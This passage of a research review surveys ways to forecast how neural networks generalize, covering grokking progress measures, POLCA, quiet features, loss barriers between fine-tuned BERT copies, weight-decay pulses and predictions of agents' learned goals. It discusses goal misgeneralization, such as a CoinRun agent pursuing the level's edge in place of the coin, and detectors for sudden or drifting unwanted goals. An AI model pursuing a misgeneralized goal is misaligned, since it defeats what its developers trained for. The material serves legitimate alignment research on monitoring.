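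Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses provide the best evidence that a network's outputs can contain information the ordinary loss doesn't capture. Someone who knows the key frequencies can compute both measures from the network's output scores on all 113 × 113 pairs, without using its weights or internal activations. So a behavioural measure could have detected the circuit before the test loss fell, if anyone had known at that point which frequencies to keep.

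*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) proposes predicting delayed generalization in modular addition with an output measure that doesn't require knowing the frequencies. Researchers run a network several times on the same test examples, switching off different neurons at random each time, and measure how much its accuracy varies. This requires access to the network's neurons, but the measure is still based on test accuracy.

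### Splitting the loss with POLCA

Averaging over examples can also hide changes. If one kind of example improves suddenly at step 1,000, another at step 1,500 and many others at different times, the average loss may fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways to find such changes. They first tracked the loss on each token separately, which is still a purely behavioural measurement. They then divided each change in that loss among different directions in which the weights had moved. They call this method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA:

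1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found. Add it to a list.
2. Remove the directions along which the average loss increased over the whole of training.
3. For each token and direction, multiply the slope of the token's loss by the distance the weights moved between two checkpoints, and add a small correction for curvature.
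4. Add up these contributions over training, which gives one curve for each token and direction.
5. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose the weights move 0.2 along a direction in which a token's loss has a slope of −0.5, and 0.1 along another in which the slope is 0.8. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.08. These changes nearly cancel, so the token's loss falls by only 0.02.

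Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, such as tens and hundreds, but not the digits that required a carry from those that didn't. No group had more than 51% carry tokens. With POLCA, the best group was 97% carry tokens and included about three-quarters of all carry tokens, not counting those the grouping algorithm had rejected as outliers.

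They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Many of the POLCA groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, the curves for noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the curves for similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Grouping by ordinary loss found only a simpler skill, completing nouns made of several tokens.

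These results partly support the behavioural view, because splitting the loss by token was enough to reveal the digit positions. But the ordinary loss curves for digits with and without a carry were hard to tell apart, even when labelled. The researchers needed information about the weights to separate them, so POLCA is not a purely behavioural method.

POLCA also provides no lead times. Kangaslahti and colleagues defined a group's main change as the point where its curve accelerates most. They found that 35.5% of POLCA's groups had their main change after step 1,000, when the average loss on addition had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a curve that changes gradually has such a point, and a late change along one direction need not come before any change in the model's answers. With random directions instead, only 3% of groups had a late main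 change, although the best group was still 90% carries.

### Progress measures in parity matching

If internal signals give real advance warning, they should change before held-out loss as well as before accuracy. Lin and Wang (2026) tested this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, using parity matching. In this task, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and classifies them as matching if both are odd or both are even. It trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. In one run, it classified every training pair correctly by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until epoch 9,625.

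The rule is simple enough that Lin and Wang could define restricted loss without first analysing a finished network. The correct answers form a checkerboard when arranged in a 48 × 48 grid, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number. At each checkpoint, Lin and Wang measured how strongly the network's output scores matched this pattern. They then calculated restricted loss, which is the loss the network would have on test pairs if its scores contained only the checkerboard and a constant.

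In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary held-out loss did. The networks were evaluated every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two measurements.

The other measures gave no more warning:

- Excluded loss fell for most of training and rose again only around the time the network generalized, not well before it as in modular addition.
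- Feature amplification, based on the work of Barak and colleagues, tracks how much of the activity in a hidden layer follows the correct rule. It stayed near zero during the plateau and rose at about the same time as the held-out loss fell.
- The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training and then changed little.

The results probably differ between the two tasks because the addition network had a working circuit long before it stopped relying on memorized answers. In parity matching, the part of the output that follows the rule seems to appear only shortly before the network generalizes, so isolating it gives little extra warning.

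How Lin and Wang selected their runs may also have shortened the lead. They required a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a quick rise in accuracy, and only 105 of 1,000 runs met all their criteria. Networks that generalized more gradually might have given longer warnings. The selected networks may also have been changing while the measures stayed flat, because the effect of brief changes in weight decay on later training became orderly about 4,000 epochs before the networks reached 90% accuracy.

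### Quiet features

The strongest evidence against relying on behaviour comes from networks that compute useful intermediate results before they can use them. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten problems for which standard algorithms exist:

- Binary arithmetic and strings: addition, multiplication, and majority of majorities, which means finding the most common bit in each of four groups and then the most common among those four results.
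- Lists of numbers: finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible from their start and finish times.
- Graphs, which are networks of connected points: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting (putting points in an order that respects the direction of their links) and minimum spanning tree (connecting all the points at the lowest total cost).

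They trained 18,544 networks with different amounts of computation. No network saw the same example twice, so, unlike in grokking, memorized answers could not explain a delay. On six of the ten tasks, the best validation loss at each level of computation improved slowly or not at all and then fell quickly. For binary addition, this loss stayed roughly constant, then dropped suddenly to near zero. Single training runs showed similar drops.

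Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions fitted to a network's internal activations, to see what happened before the drop. They probed for intermediate results from the standard algorithms, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points to visit next in breadth-first search. They fitted each probe on 10,000 examples, tested it on another 1,000, and compared the results with those from networks that still had random weights. Some of the intermediate results became readable while the validation loss had barely moved, and they call these quiet features.

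The researchers tested whether trained networks used the features by removing them. They replaced each activation vector with the nearest one from which the probe could no longer detect whether the feature was present. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that of a network from which they had removed a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Extra fall in accuracy, percentage points |
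|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 75.1 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 43.6 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 4.1 |

Not every feature mattered in every network. Removing the next bit of the first number reduced accuracy by 92.7 points in 32-bit addition, but by only 6.4 points with 64 bits and not at all with 16 bits.

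In binary addition, a network can learn something essential without improving its answers. Most output bits depend on one bit from each number and on the carry. Suppose a network has learned to compute the carry, which is 1 here, but not to combine the two input bits. The four possible pairs of input bits (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1) give output bits of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so learning the carry does not lower the loss. The last output bit is an exception because it is the final carry. For the other bits, scoring the same answers more finely would not detect that the network had learned the carry.

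Naidu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the tasks are all-or-nothing and partial results go unused until the model has learned the rest of the procedure. They propose using probes to warn that a model is approaching a new ability. Since they took the features from textbook algorithms, a researcher could choose such probes before training if the network is likely to use a similar algorithm.

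One reason for caution is that removing a feature from a trained network shows that it matters there, but not that the feature's early version mattered. After the loss fell, many quiet features became harder to read again, which may mean that the networks had started to represent them differently.

The comparison also gave the probes an advantage, because Naidu and colleagues plotted probe results separately for the beginning, middle and end of the sequence but averaged the validation loss over all output positions. A network that had perfectly learned one of the 17 output bits in 16-bit addition would lower the average loss on those bits by only about 6%. Plotting the loss for each position would be a fairer test of the behavioural view.

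The probes could raise false alarms. Some networks trained with too little computation to succeed at the task also had quiet features when training ended. These features showed that part of the solution was present, but not that the network would complete it.

### Lead times against three baselines

How impressive a lead time is depends on the behavioural baseline, meaning the measure of behaviour that the signal is supposed to anticipate:

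- **Accuracy** on held-out examples, usually when it reaches a target such as 95%.
- **Held-out loss or answer margin**, which can improve before the network's chosen answers change.
- **Behaviour on separating inputs**, which are off-distribution inputs designed so that the candidate rules give different answers.

For most of the signals proposed so far, the published lead uses only one of the first two.

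| Signal | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss in modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Test loss | About 8,000 epochs |
| Growth of relevant weights in sparse parity (Barak and colleagues) | Loss on new examples | Changes first, no single figure |
| Carry in binary addition (Naidu and colleagues) | Average validation loss | Changes first, no single figure |
| Restricted loss in parity matching (Lin and Wang) | Held-out loss | About 50 epochs |
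| Feature amplification in parity matching (Lin and Wang) | Held-out loss | About zero |
| LLC in modular addition (Cullen and colleagues) | Loss on unseen examples | Little or none |
| Distance between embeddings of consecutive numbers (Gu and colleagues) | Test loss | None |
| Commutator defect in modular arithmetic (Xu) | 90% test accuracy | 600–1,600 steps |
| ILDR in modular multiplication (Golwala) | 95% test accuracy | 500–1,300 steps |
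| Spectral entropy in modular addition (Truong and colleagues) | 99% test accuracy | 1,020 steps on average |

The excluded loss, the weights in sparse parity and the quiet features all changed before the loss did, so a coarse metric cannot explain their leads. However, researchers need to know something about the solution to compute them. They can compute the last three signals in the table without that knowledge, but the published leads for those signals were measured only against accuracy. Some or all of each lead might disappear in a comparison with held-out loss. That seems especially likely for ILDR, since accuracy was often well above chance within 200 steps of the alarm.

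Internal signals can still be useful even if they change at the same time as held-out loss. Computing that loss requires held-out examples with known answers, whereas the commutator defect, spectral entropy and the LLC need only training data. These internal measures could therefore save time or money where test examples are scarce.

More recent work has made the comparisons stricter, though not always by changing the baseline. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports lead times together with false-alarm rates, and its test set includes 12 networks that did not grok and five that did, but it still measures lead time to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compares its forecasts with simpler methods, including one that uses early oscillations in the loss curve to predict whether a network will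 grok. It also reports that its own label-free spectral indicator failed a confirmation test, and criticizes earlier work on such indicators for omitting lead times, false-alarm rates and comparisons with baselines.

None of the leads in the table comes from a test on separating inputs. The held-out examples in the grokking experiments are of the same kind as the training examples, so they can distinguish a general rule from memorization but can't distinguish two rules that agree on every example of that kind. Likewise, measuring action probabilities on ordinary CoinRun levels would help tell apart an agent heading for the coin and one heading for the right-hand edge only if their probabilities happened to differ on those levels.

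The closest evidence comes from Hoogland and colleagues' regression network and one of Urdshals and Urdshals' list-sorting networks. Both got worse on inputs outside the training distribution while the local learning coefficient (LLC) fell. Neither study reported that the LLC began to fall before performance got worse.

Continuous measures are also useful on separating inputs. In a CoinRun level where the coin is away from the right-hand edge, researchers could measure the probability that the agent moves towards the coin at each checkpoint, instead of counting how often it reaches the coin. This might reveal a gradual change before the agent's path changes, which would give internal signals a harder baseline to beat.

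## Predicting from early checkpoints which solution a run will reach

Most of the signals compared so far respond to a change that has already begun inside the network. Earlier in training, one could try to predict whether the network will generalize, when it will do so, or which rule it will apply to new inputs. The rule is rarely in doubt in grokking experiments, because the task has one known rule to learn. But it matters most for learned goals, because two agents with different goals could both generalize to new levels at the same point in training.

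### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for an early sign of whether a long training run was worth continuing. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects, using many settings of learning rate and weight decay. They noticed that the loss tended to oscillate in networks that later generalized.

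To measure this, they remove the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and compute the energy of what remains, which is essentially its variance. A loss that alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below its trend has a variance of 0.01, which rises to 0.09 if the swings grow to 0.3. This requires no test examples and no knowledge of the task. In one of their addition runs, the network had nearly memorized its training data before step 300 and generalized around step 7,000, so a correct forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before the network generalized.

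There is little evidence that such forecasts would be correct. Notsawo and colleagues plotted the energy for each combination of settings next to the validation accuracy at step 10,000, and the two patterns look alike. They did not propose a threshold or count how often one would have predicted the outcome correctly. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without leading to grokking. The comparison is between settings, so it does not show whether oscillations could distinguish runs that differ only in random seed.

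For the timing, they fitted a formula to the step t at which a network first reaches 100% validation accuracy:

t = a r^(−γ) + b

Here r is the share of the table used for training, and a, γ and b are constants fitted to earlier runs. If γ were 2 and b were zero, halving the training data would quadruple the predicted time. They used the formula to decide when to give up on a run, counting a network as a failure if it had not generalized 1,000 steps after the predicted time. The formula requires no checkpoint, but it gives a finite time for any amount of data above zero, which would be wrong if networks with too little data never generalize.

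### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that there is such a minimum. In their explanation, a network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. This usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights, and training gradually favours the more efficient circuit.

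Grokking then requires three conditions. The network must be able to solve the training set either by memorizing or with a generalizing circuit, and the generalizing circuit must be both more efficient and slower to learn. The network memorizes first because that is quicker, then shifts its weights towards the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues built a simplified model with two fixed lookup tables in place of real circuits, and it grokked when all three conditions held. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

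The critical dataset size arises because a memorizing circuit has to store one more answer for each added training example, which takes larger weights. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer for the new example, so it can stay as it is.

Suppose that, to reach a certain level of confidence, the generalizing circuit needs 1,000 units of weight however many examples there are, while the memorizing circuit needs one unit per example. Memorizing then needs half as much weight as generalizing with 500 examples, and twice as much with 2,000. The two need equal weight at 1,000 examples, which is the critical size in this invented case. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size would not change. As with the critical sample size from the free energy formula, more data favours a different solution, but here the reason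 is the size of the weights.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They isolated memorization by training networks on random answers, which contain no rule to learn. They isolated generalization by using large training sets and checking that more than 95% of the size of the output scores came from the waves of the known addition algorithm. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while generalizing networks did not, as the theory predicted. But efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

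Two further predictions were about behaviour that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported before.

**Ungrokking.** If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should lose the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then on subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy stayed high for the larger subsets and fell to near zero for the smaller ones, with a sharp boundary between them. The boundary was in the same place for every strength of weight decay they tried, which matches a fairly specific prediction of the theory. This differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new material, because the researchers only removed examples.

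**Semi-grokking.** Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so the theory allows but does not require a network to end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended this way, including one whose test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused on several plateaus, before generalizing fully.

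With this theory, researchers can predict before training whether a network will generalize by comparing the number of examples with the critical size. But they have to find the critical size by training networks on the same task, and it shifts with the random seed. The prediction is therefore most reliable far from the boundary, where it is least needed. It also gives little information about timing. Varma and colleagues say it is still unclear why the time to grok grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, and why generalizing circuits develop slowly.

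These results also make false alarms harder to count. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 20% of the same addition table, about 2,554 examples, and it had not generalized when training ended at epoch 40,000. That is more examples than in any training set Varma and colleagues used to look for semi-grokking, and they had chosen those sizes to be slightly above their estimate of the critical size. If the estimate carries over to Nanda and colleagues' set-up, the 20% network might have generalized with much longer training, in which case an alarm during that run would have been early rather than false.

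The theory's main limitation is that it depends on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. They also expect realistic training to be less tidy, since a model there needs many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, and there is no clear gap between memorizing and generalizing.

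### Fine-tuned models that learn different rules from the same data

The random seed can also affect which rule a network learns. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, that were further trained on a specific task. The copies started with the same pre-trained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

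In the main task, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. "The driver was thanked by the nurse" follows from "The nurse thanked the driver", but "The nurse was thanked by the driver" does not. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would answer yes both times. This shortcut works on many ordinary examples, so Juneja and colleagues used a separate test set, HANS, in which it gives wrong answers. Models with similar scores on ordinary examples differed widely on HANS.

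They then looked for this difference in the geometry of the loss. Given two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the loss of intermediate models with weights

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the two models. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has the highest loss, 0.7, the barrier is 0.3.

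This definition can miss a hump between two dips. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises back to 0.5, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, even though the middle of the path is 0.2 above the dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the path and is 0.2 here.

Low-loss paths connected the five models with the best scores on the word-overlap part of HANS to one another, and likewise the five with the worst, but there were barriers between the two groups. Sorting the models by convexity gap alone produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure, but tended to rely on a different shortcut, judging that the first sentence implies the second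 whenever the second is a grammatical unit of the first. Cluster membership predicted the HANS score much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. Models trained to recognize paraphrases and models trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical also formed clusters that matched differences in behaviour.

The convexity gap is interesting for learned goals because it uses only the loss on ordinary examples, so researchers could discover that two runs had reached different solutions before thinking of a test that separates them. They would still need such a test to find out what the difference was. The clusters also miss some differences. For example, cluster membership was a poor predictor of one of the shortcuts in HANS, which accepts any second sentence made of consecutive words from the first.

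Ordinary test scores also differed somewhat between the clusters, so performance on familiar inputs partly distinguished them as well. The method probably also depends on the models sharing a pre-trained starting point. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from identical random weights. A barrier between such networks would not be good evidence that they had learned different rules.

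Paraphrase models near the boundary of the word-overlap cluster sometimes moved to the other cluster later in training, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Juneja and colleagues suggest from this that connections between models early in training may predict which shortcut each will end up using, but they did not test such predictions. Predicting a new run's shortcut this way would also require a set of comparable runs to measure it against.

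### When the solution stops being easy to change

Even a perfect measure cannot give a reliable early forecast if small disturbances can still change where the run is going. Lin and Wang tested how long this remains possible in networks that grok. Their method is to disturb the network briefly, let training continue as normal, and see what is different at the end:

1. Save the complete state of a run, including the weights and the optimizer's running averages.
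2. Start ten copies from that state. In five of them, increase the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25, and in the other five reduce it by the same amounts.
3. After 500 epochs, restore the original weight decay and continue training.
4. Record how much earlier or later each copy generalizes than the undisturbed run.
5. Take each copy and the undisturbed run at the moment they first reach 95% test accuracy, and measure the barrier in test loss between them.

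They call the temporary change a pulse. They repeated the procedure every 25 epochs, starting once the network had memorized its training data and stopping 1,000 epochs before it reached 95% test accuracy.

| Task | Runs | How they chose the runs | Pulse starts | Copies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 30 | First 30 to qualify out of 1,000 screened | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | 24 | All that qualified out of 508 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
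| Addition modulo 67 | 16 | No selection | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | 70 | | 23,926 | 239,260 |

The pulses were small. In parity matching, the normal weight decay was 5, so a pulse changed it by only 1% to 5%.

The parity-matching run described earlier, for example, reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Weight-decay pulses before about epoch 5,000 had unpredictable effects on when the network generalized, and stronger pulses did not reliably have larger effects. The effects became orderly between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. From then on, raising the weight decay made the network generalize earlier, lowering it made the network generalize later, and stronger pulses caused larger shifts.

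The barriers changed at about the same time. After an early pulse, a high barrier often separated the disturbed copy from the undisturbed run, even though both had reached 95% test accuracy. After a late pulse, the barrier was close to zero, but the copy still generalized earlier or later than the undisturbed run. Early pulses could therefore send the network to a different solution, while late ones mainly changed how quickly it reached the same one. Lin and Wang call this canalization, a term from biology for development that becomes harder to divert as it proceeds.

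Across the 30 parity-matching runs, they measured orderliness by how closely the shifts in timing followed a straight line as the pulses got stronger. Five points in random order would fit a line with an average R² of 0.25, so they rescaled the measure so that 0.25 became zero and a perfect fit stayed at one. The rescaled measure rose towards one as the runs approached generalization. Shrinking weights do not explain this rise, because the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of this time and its changes were unrelated to the increase in orderliness.

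The other two tasks showed the same general pattern, but the two changes did not always coincide. In modular addition, barriers were low well before the timing effects became orderly. In a separate experiment, when Lin and Wang replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, orderly effects appeared only shortly before generalization, and the barrier in test loss was close to zero almost throughout.

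A late pulse also leaves less time for two copies to drift apart, which alone could lower the barrier. To check this, Lin and Wang compared pulses that began when the effects first became orderly with pulses that began 500 epochs earlier, following both for several thousand epochs in three runs. The earlier pulses changed the direction in which the weights moved, while the paths mostly overlapped after the later ones. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation, although the comparison used only the two main directions of variation.

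The barriers also leave out copies that had not reached 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000, and some parity-matching runs had many such copies. Preventing a network from generalizing is arguably the largest change a pulse could make, so the barriers alone may understate how sensitive some runs were.

It is less clear whether an early pulse ever changed the rule. Two networks with a barrier between them could compute the same rule with different weights, as Nanda and colleagues' addition networks did using different key frequencies. Barriers separated different strategies in Juneja and colleagues' models, but those models had different shortcuts available. Lin and Wang compared copies that had all reached 95% accuracy on tests of the intended rule, and did not look for inputs on which the copies disagreed.

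These results suggest a rough limit on how early a dependable forecast can be made. The networks trained on all their examples at every step, so the order of the data added no randomness, and the state at epoch 1,000 determined the final solution. But a change of a few per cent in weight decay could be enough to alter that solution. A forecaster would need a measure that could detect equally small differences, and would also have to know that nobody would adjust the settings later. In the example run, a forecast could have become dependable around epoch 5,000, more than 4,000 epochs before the network generalized.

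Small corrections stop working at the same point. If the solution is no longer sensitive to small disturbances, a slight change in weight decay will not replace it with a better one. A stronger intervention might, since ungrokking shows that changing the training data can undo even a finished solution.

The pulses cannot serve as a forecast because finding them takes too much training. To learn whether a run has settled at a given checkpoint, researchers have to train ten copies until they generalize, and by then they could have trained the original. Testing the example run took 3,310 copies. A practical method would need a measure that takes less compute and changes at the same time as the pulses. The standard progress measures did not change at that time on this task.

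### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict what an agent will pursue from the ordered list of goals it trained on, without examining any of its checkpoints. Their work is a first example of Developmental Cognitive Interpretability, an approach that describes an agent's goals with a few hidden quantities and models how training changes those quantities. The approach assumes that information about training is enough to predict these changes, once researchers have studied similar agents.

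The agents moved through small mazes, which they saw as images, and received a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in turn, for 3 million steps per goal. Some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward. In total, 298 agents were trained, with different training histories.

Brown and Young tested what each agent had learned to pursue by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one, if either, it reached first. They used 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been part of a goal, and tested all 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes each. These are separating inputs because they can show whether an agent trained on red crosses favours red objects or crosses.

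An agent's preferences over the 276 pairs of objects could in principle have been unrelated. Brown and Young tested whether 24 scores, one per object, were enough to describe them. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

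The scores depended on the whole training history. Agents usually valued shape more than colour, and valued crosses most. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, so an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still sought blue objects and diamonds. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent acquired a much weaker preference for the second goal's shape than it otherwise would have.

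The method for predicting these effects, called latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training would change it. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its colour value and its shape value, and training raises both equally until the goal's total reaches 2. Suppose an agent trains first on red crosses and then on red diamonds:

| Feature | After red crosses | After red diamonds as well | Red diamonds only |
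|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training has to add only 1 more. Training splits this between red and diamond, so red becomes stronger and diamond ends up with half the value it would have had on its own. The preference for crosses persists because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The full method adds a table of numbers that lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature affect another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

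Brown and Young measured the error of their predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. For training histories left out of the fitting, the average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. Fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the lowest error possible for any method based on such scores. When they fitted the method only to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two, the error was 0.185, about half that of the uniform guess. They also report that the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, but that figure comes from the agents they fitted it to.

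The order of training contributed little to these results. A version of the method that ignored which goal came first had an error of 0.155 on new histories, almost the same as the full version. A version that used only the last goal did clearly worse, with an error of 0.207. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier goals still matter, but weaker evidence that the simulation captures how preferences develop over time. Brown and Young also compared the predictions only with finished agents, so they haven't tested whether the method can predict when during training a preference will change.

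The claim that training information is enough also needs qualifying. Predicting a new agent's choices requires no checkpoint from that agent, but Brown and Young first had to observe the choices of many similar agents on inputs that separated colour from shape. A researcher who had not thought to test colour against shape would have had no such data for fitting a predictor.

The random seed is a more basic difficulty. Juneja and colleagues' models had the same training examples and settings, yet some learned one shortcut and some another. A method that uses only the training history must give the same prediction for all of them, so telling them apart requires information from the runs themselves. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They point out that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but their results don't show how much two agents with identical histories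 would differ.

They also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and maze tasks with at most two stages, and have not yet tested the method on language models. A simpler next step would be to repeat some of the 298 histories with many seeds. If agents with the same history nearly always had the same preferences, an early checkpoint would add little information in these mazes. If their preferences often differed, researchers could test whether the differences were already measurable early in training.

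## Whether learned goals change in jumps or by gradual drift

Brown and Young tested each agent only after training, so their results don't show how its preferences changed during training. An agent trained on red crosses and then on red diamonds might have acquired its liking for diamonds within a few hundred steps or gradually over 3 million. Early warning requires different detectors for sudden and gradual changes.

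Suppose researchers measure an internal signal at every checkpoint, and noise moves it by about 1 unit from one checkpoint to the next. If the signal jumps by 10 units between consecutive checkpoints, they can notice this by comparing each checkpoint with the one before. If it moves by 0.1 units at each of 100 checkpoints, the total change is also 10 units, but each step is far smaller than the noise. To see this drift, researchers have to compare the current checkpoint with a much earlier reference checkpoint and decide how large a difference to tolerate.

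Detecting gradual drift requires a reference point and a tolerance for distance from it, and both are hard to choose. Training is supposed to change the network, so this distance will grow even if nothing is wrong. A checkpoint from very early in training may not yet have a goal to compare with, while a later one may already have the unwanted goal. If researchers keep moving the reference point forward, a slow change can stay within the tolerance each time. A detector for jumps also needs a threshold, but the flat period before a jump helps researchers set it by showing how much the signal normally varies.

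### Why a goal might change suddenly

One argument for jumps is that the parts of a circuit may be useful only together. Nanda and colleagues suggested this for induction heads, which provide an ability, not a goal. The argument would also apply to goals if pursuing a goal takes several parts. For example, an agent that goes to a coin wherever it lies needs one part to locate the coin and another to turn the location into movement, and neither part helps it collect more coins without the other.

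Suppose these two parts have strengths u and v, and together bring an extra reward of u × v. The pressure to strengthen u is then proportional to v, and the pressure to strengthen v is proportional to u. If both start at 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to the other's strength, they grow exponentially. Halfway through the time it takes them to reach 1, each has a strength of 0.1, but the extra reward is only 0.01, or 1% of its final value. The behaviour seems to appear suddenly although both parts grew smoothly. Measuring either part would have given an earlier warning, if researchers had known what to measure.

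The other argument is that a simple policy (a rule for choosing actions) can delay the learning of a better but more complex one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is the best average reward an agent could earn minus the average reward it does earn. It proves, under some assumptions about the environment, that regret trades off against the local learning coefficient (LLC) as loss does. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour a simple policy with high regret until it has seen enough episodes, then switch abruptly to a complex one with lower regret.

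Elliott and colleagues contrast this with a common assumption that training refines and adds to earlier policies. In their account, early and late policies can work in fundamentally different ways. An agent may fail to learn the best policy because a simpler one is still favoured for the amount of data the agent has seen. They consider goal misgeneralization a likely example, since the intended goal may require a more complex policy than an alternative that earns nearly as much reward.

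However, more data favours the complex policy only if that policy earns more reward in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end and going to the coin earned the same reward. By this argument, the simpler of the two policies would stay favoured however long training lasted. So the theory predicts a jump towards the intended goal only if pursuing that goal and pursuing the alternatives earn different rewards in some training episodes. As with the original formula, it is uncertain how well this prediction applies to ordinary training.

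### Why a goal might drift

The case for gradual change comes largely from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain how people form values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences that affect decisions in particular contexts. These influences, called shards, form through reinforcement. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward centre strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend.

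The later essay *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby gradually learns to grab the pouch, to move around to find it, and to keep track of where it might be. These are separate habits that happen to serve the same end.

Udell and Noosphere89 apply the same idea to artificial agents in an overview of the theory on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A shard in a neural network is a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts. If that behaviour earns a reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, and similar inputs become more likely to activate the shard.

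An agent in CoinRun might therefore have one tendency to approach visible coins, another to run right across open ground and a third to jump at walls. Its learned goal would be the combined result of many such tendencies, and each reward would slightly shift the balance between them. A detector designed to catch one new mechanism appearing suddenly could miss this gradual change.

But shard theory alone does not imply gradual drift. Each reward must also have a small effect compared with the tendencies' existing strength. A new tendency could form quickly, especially if nothing competes with it.

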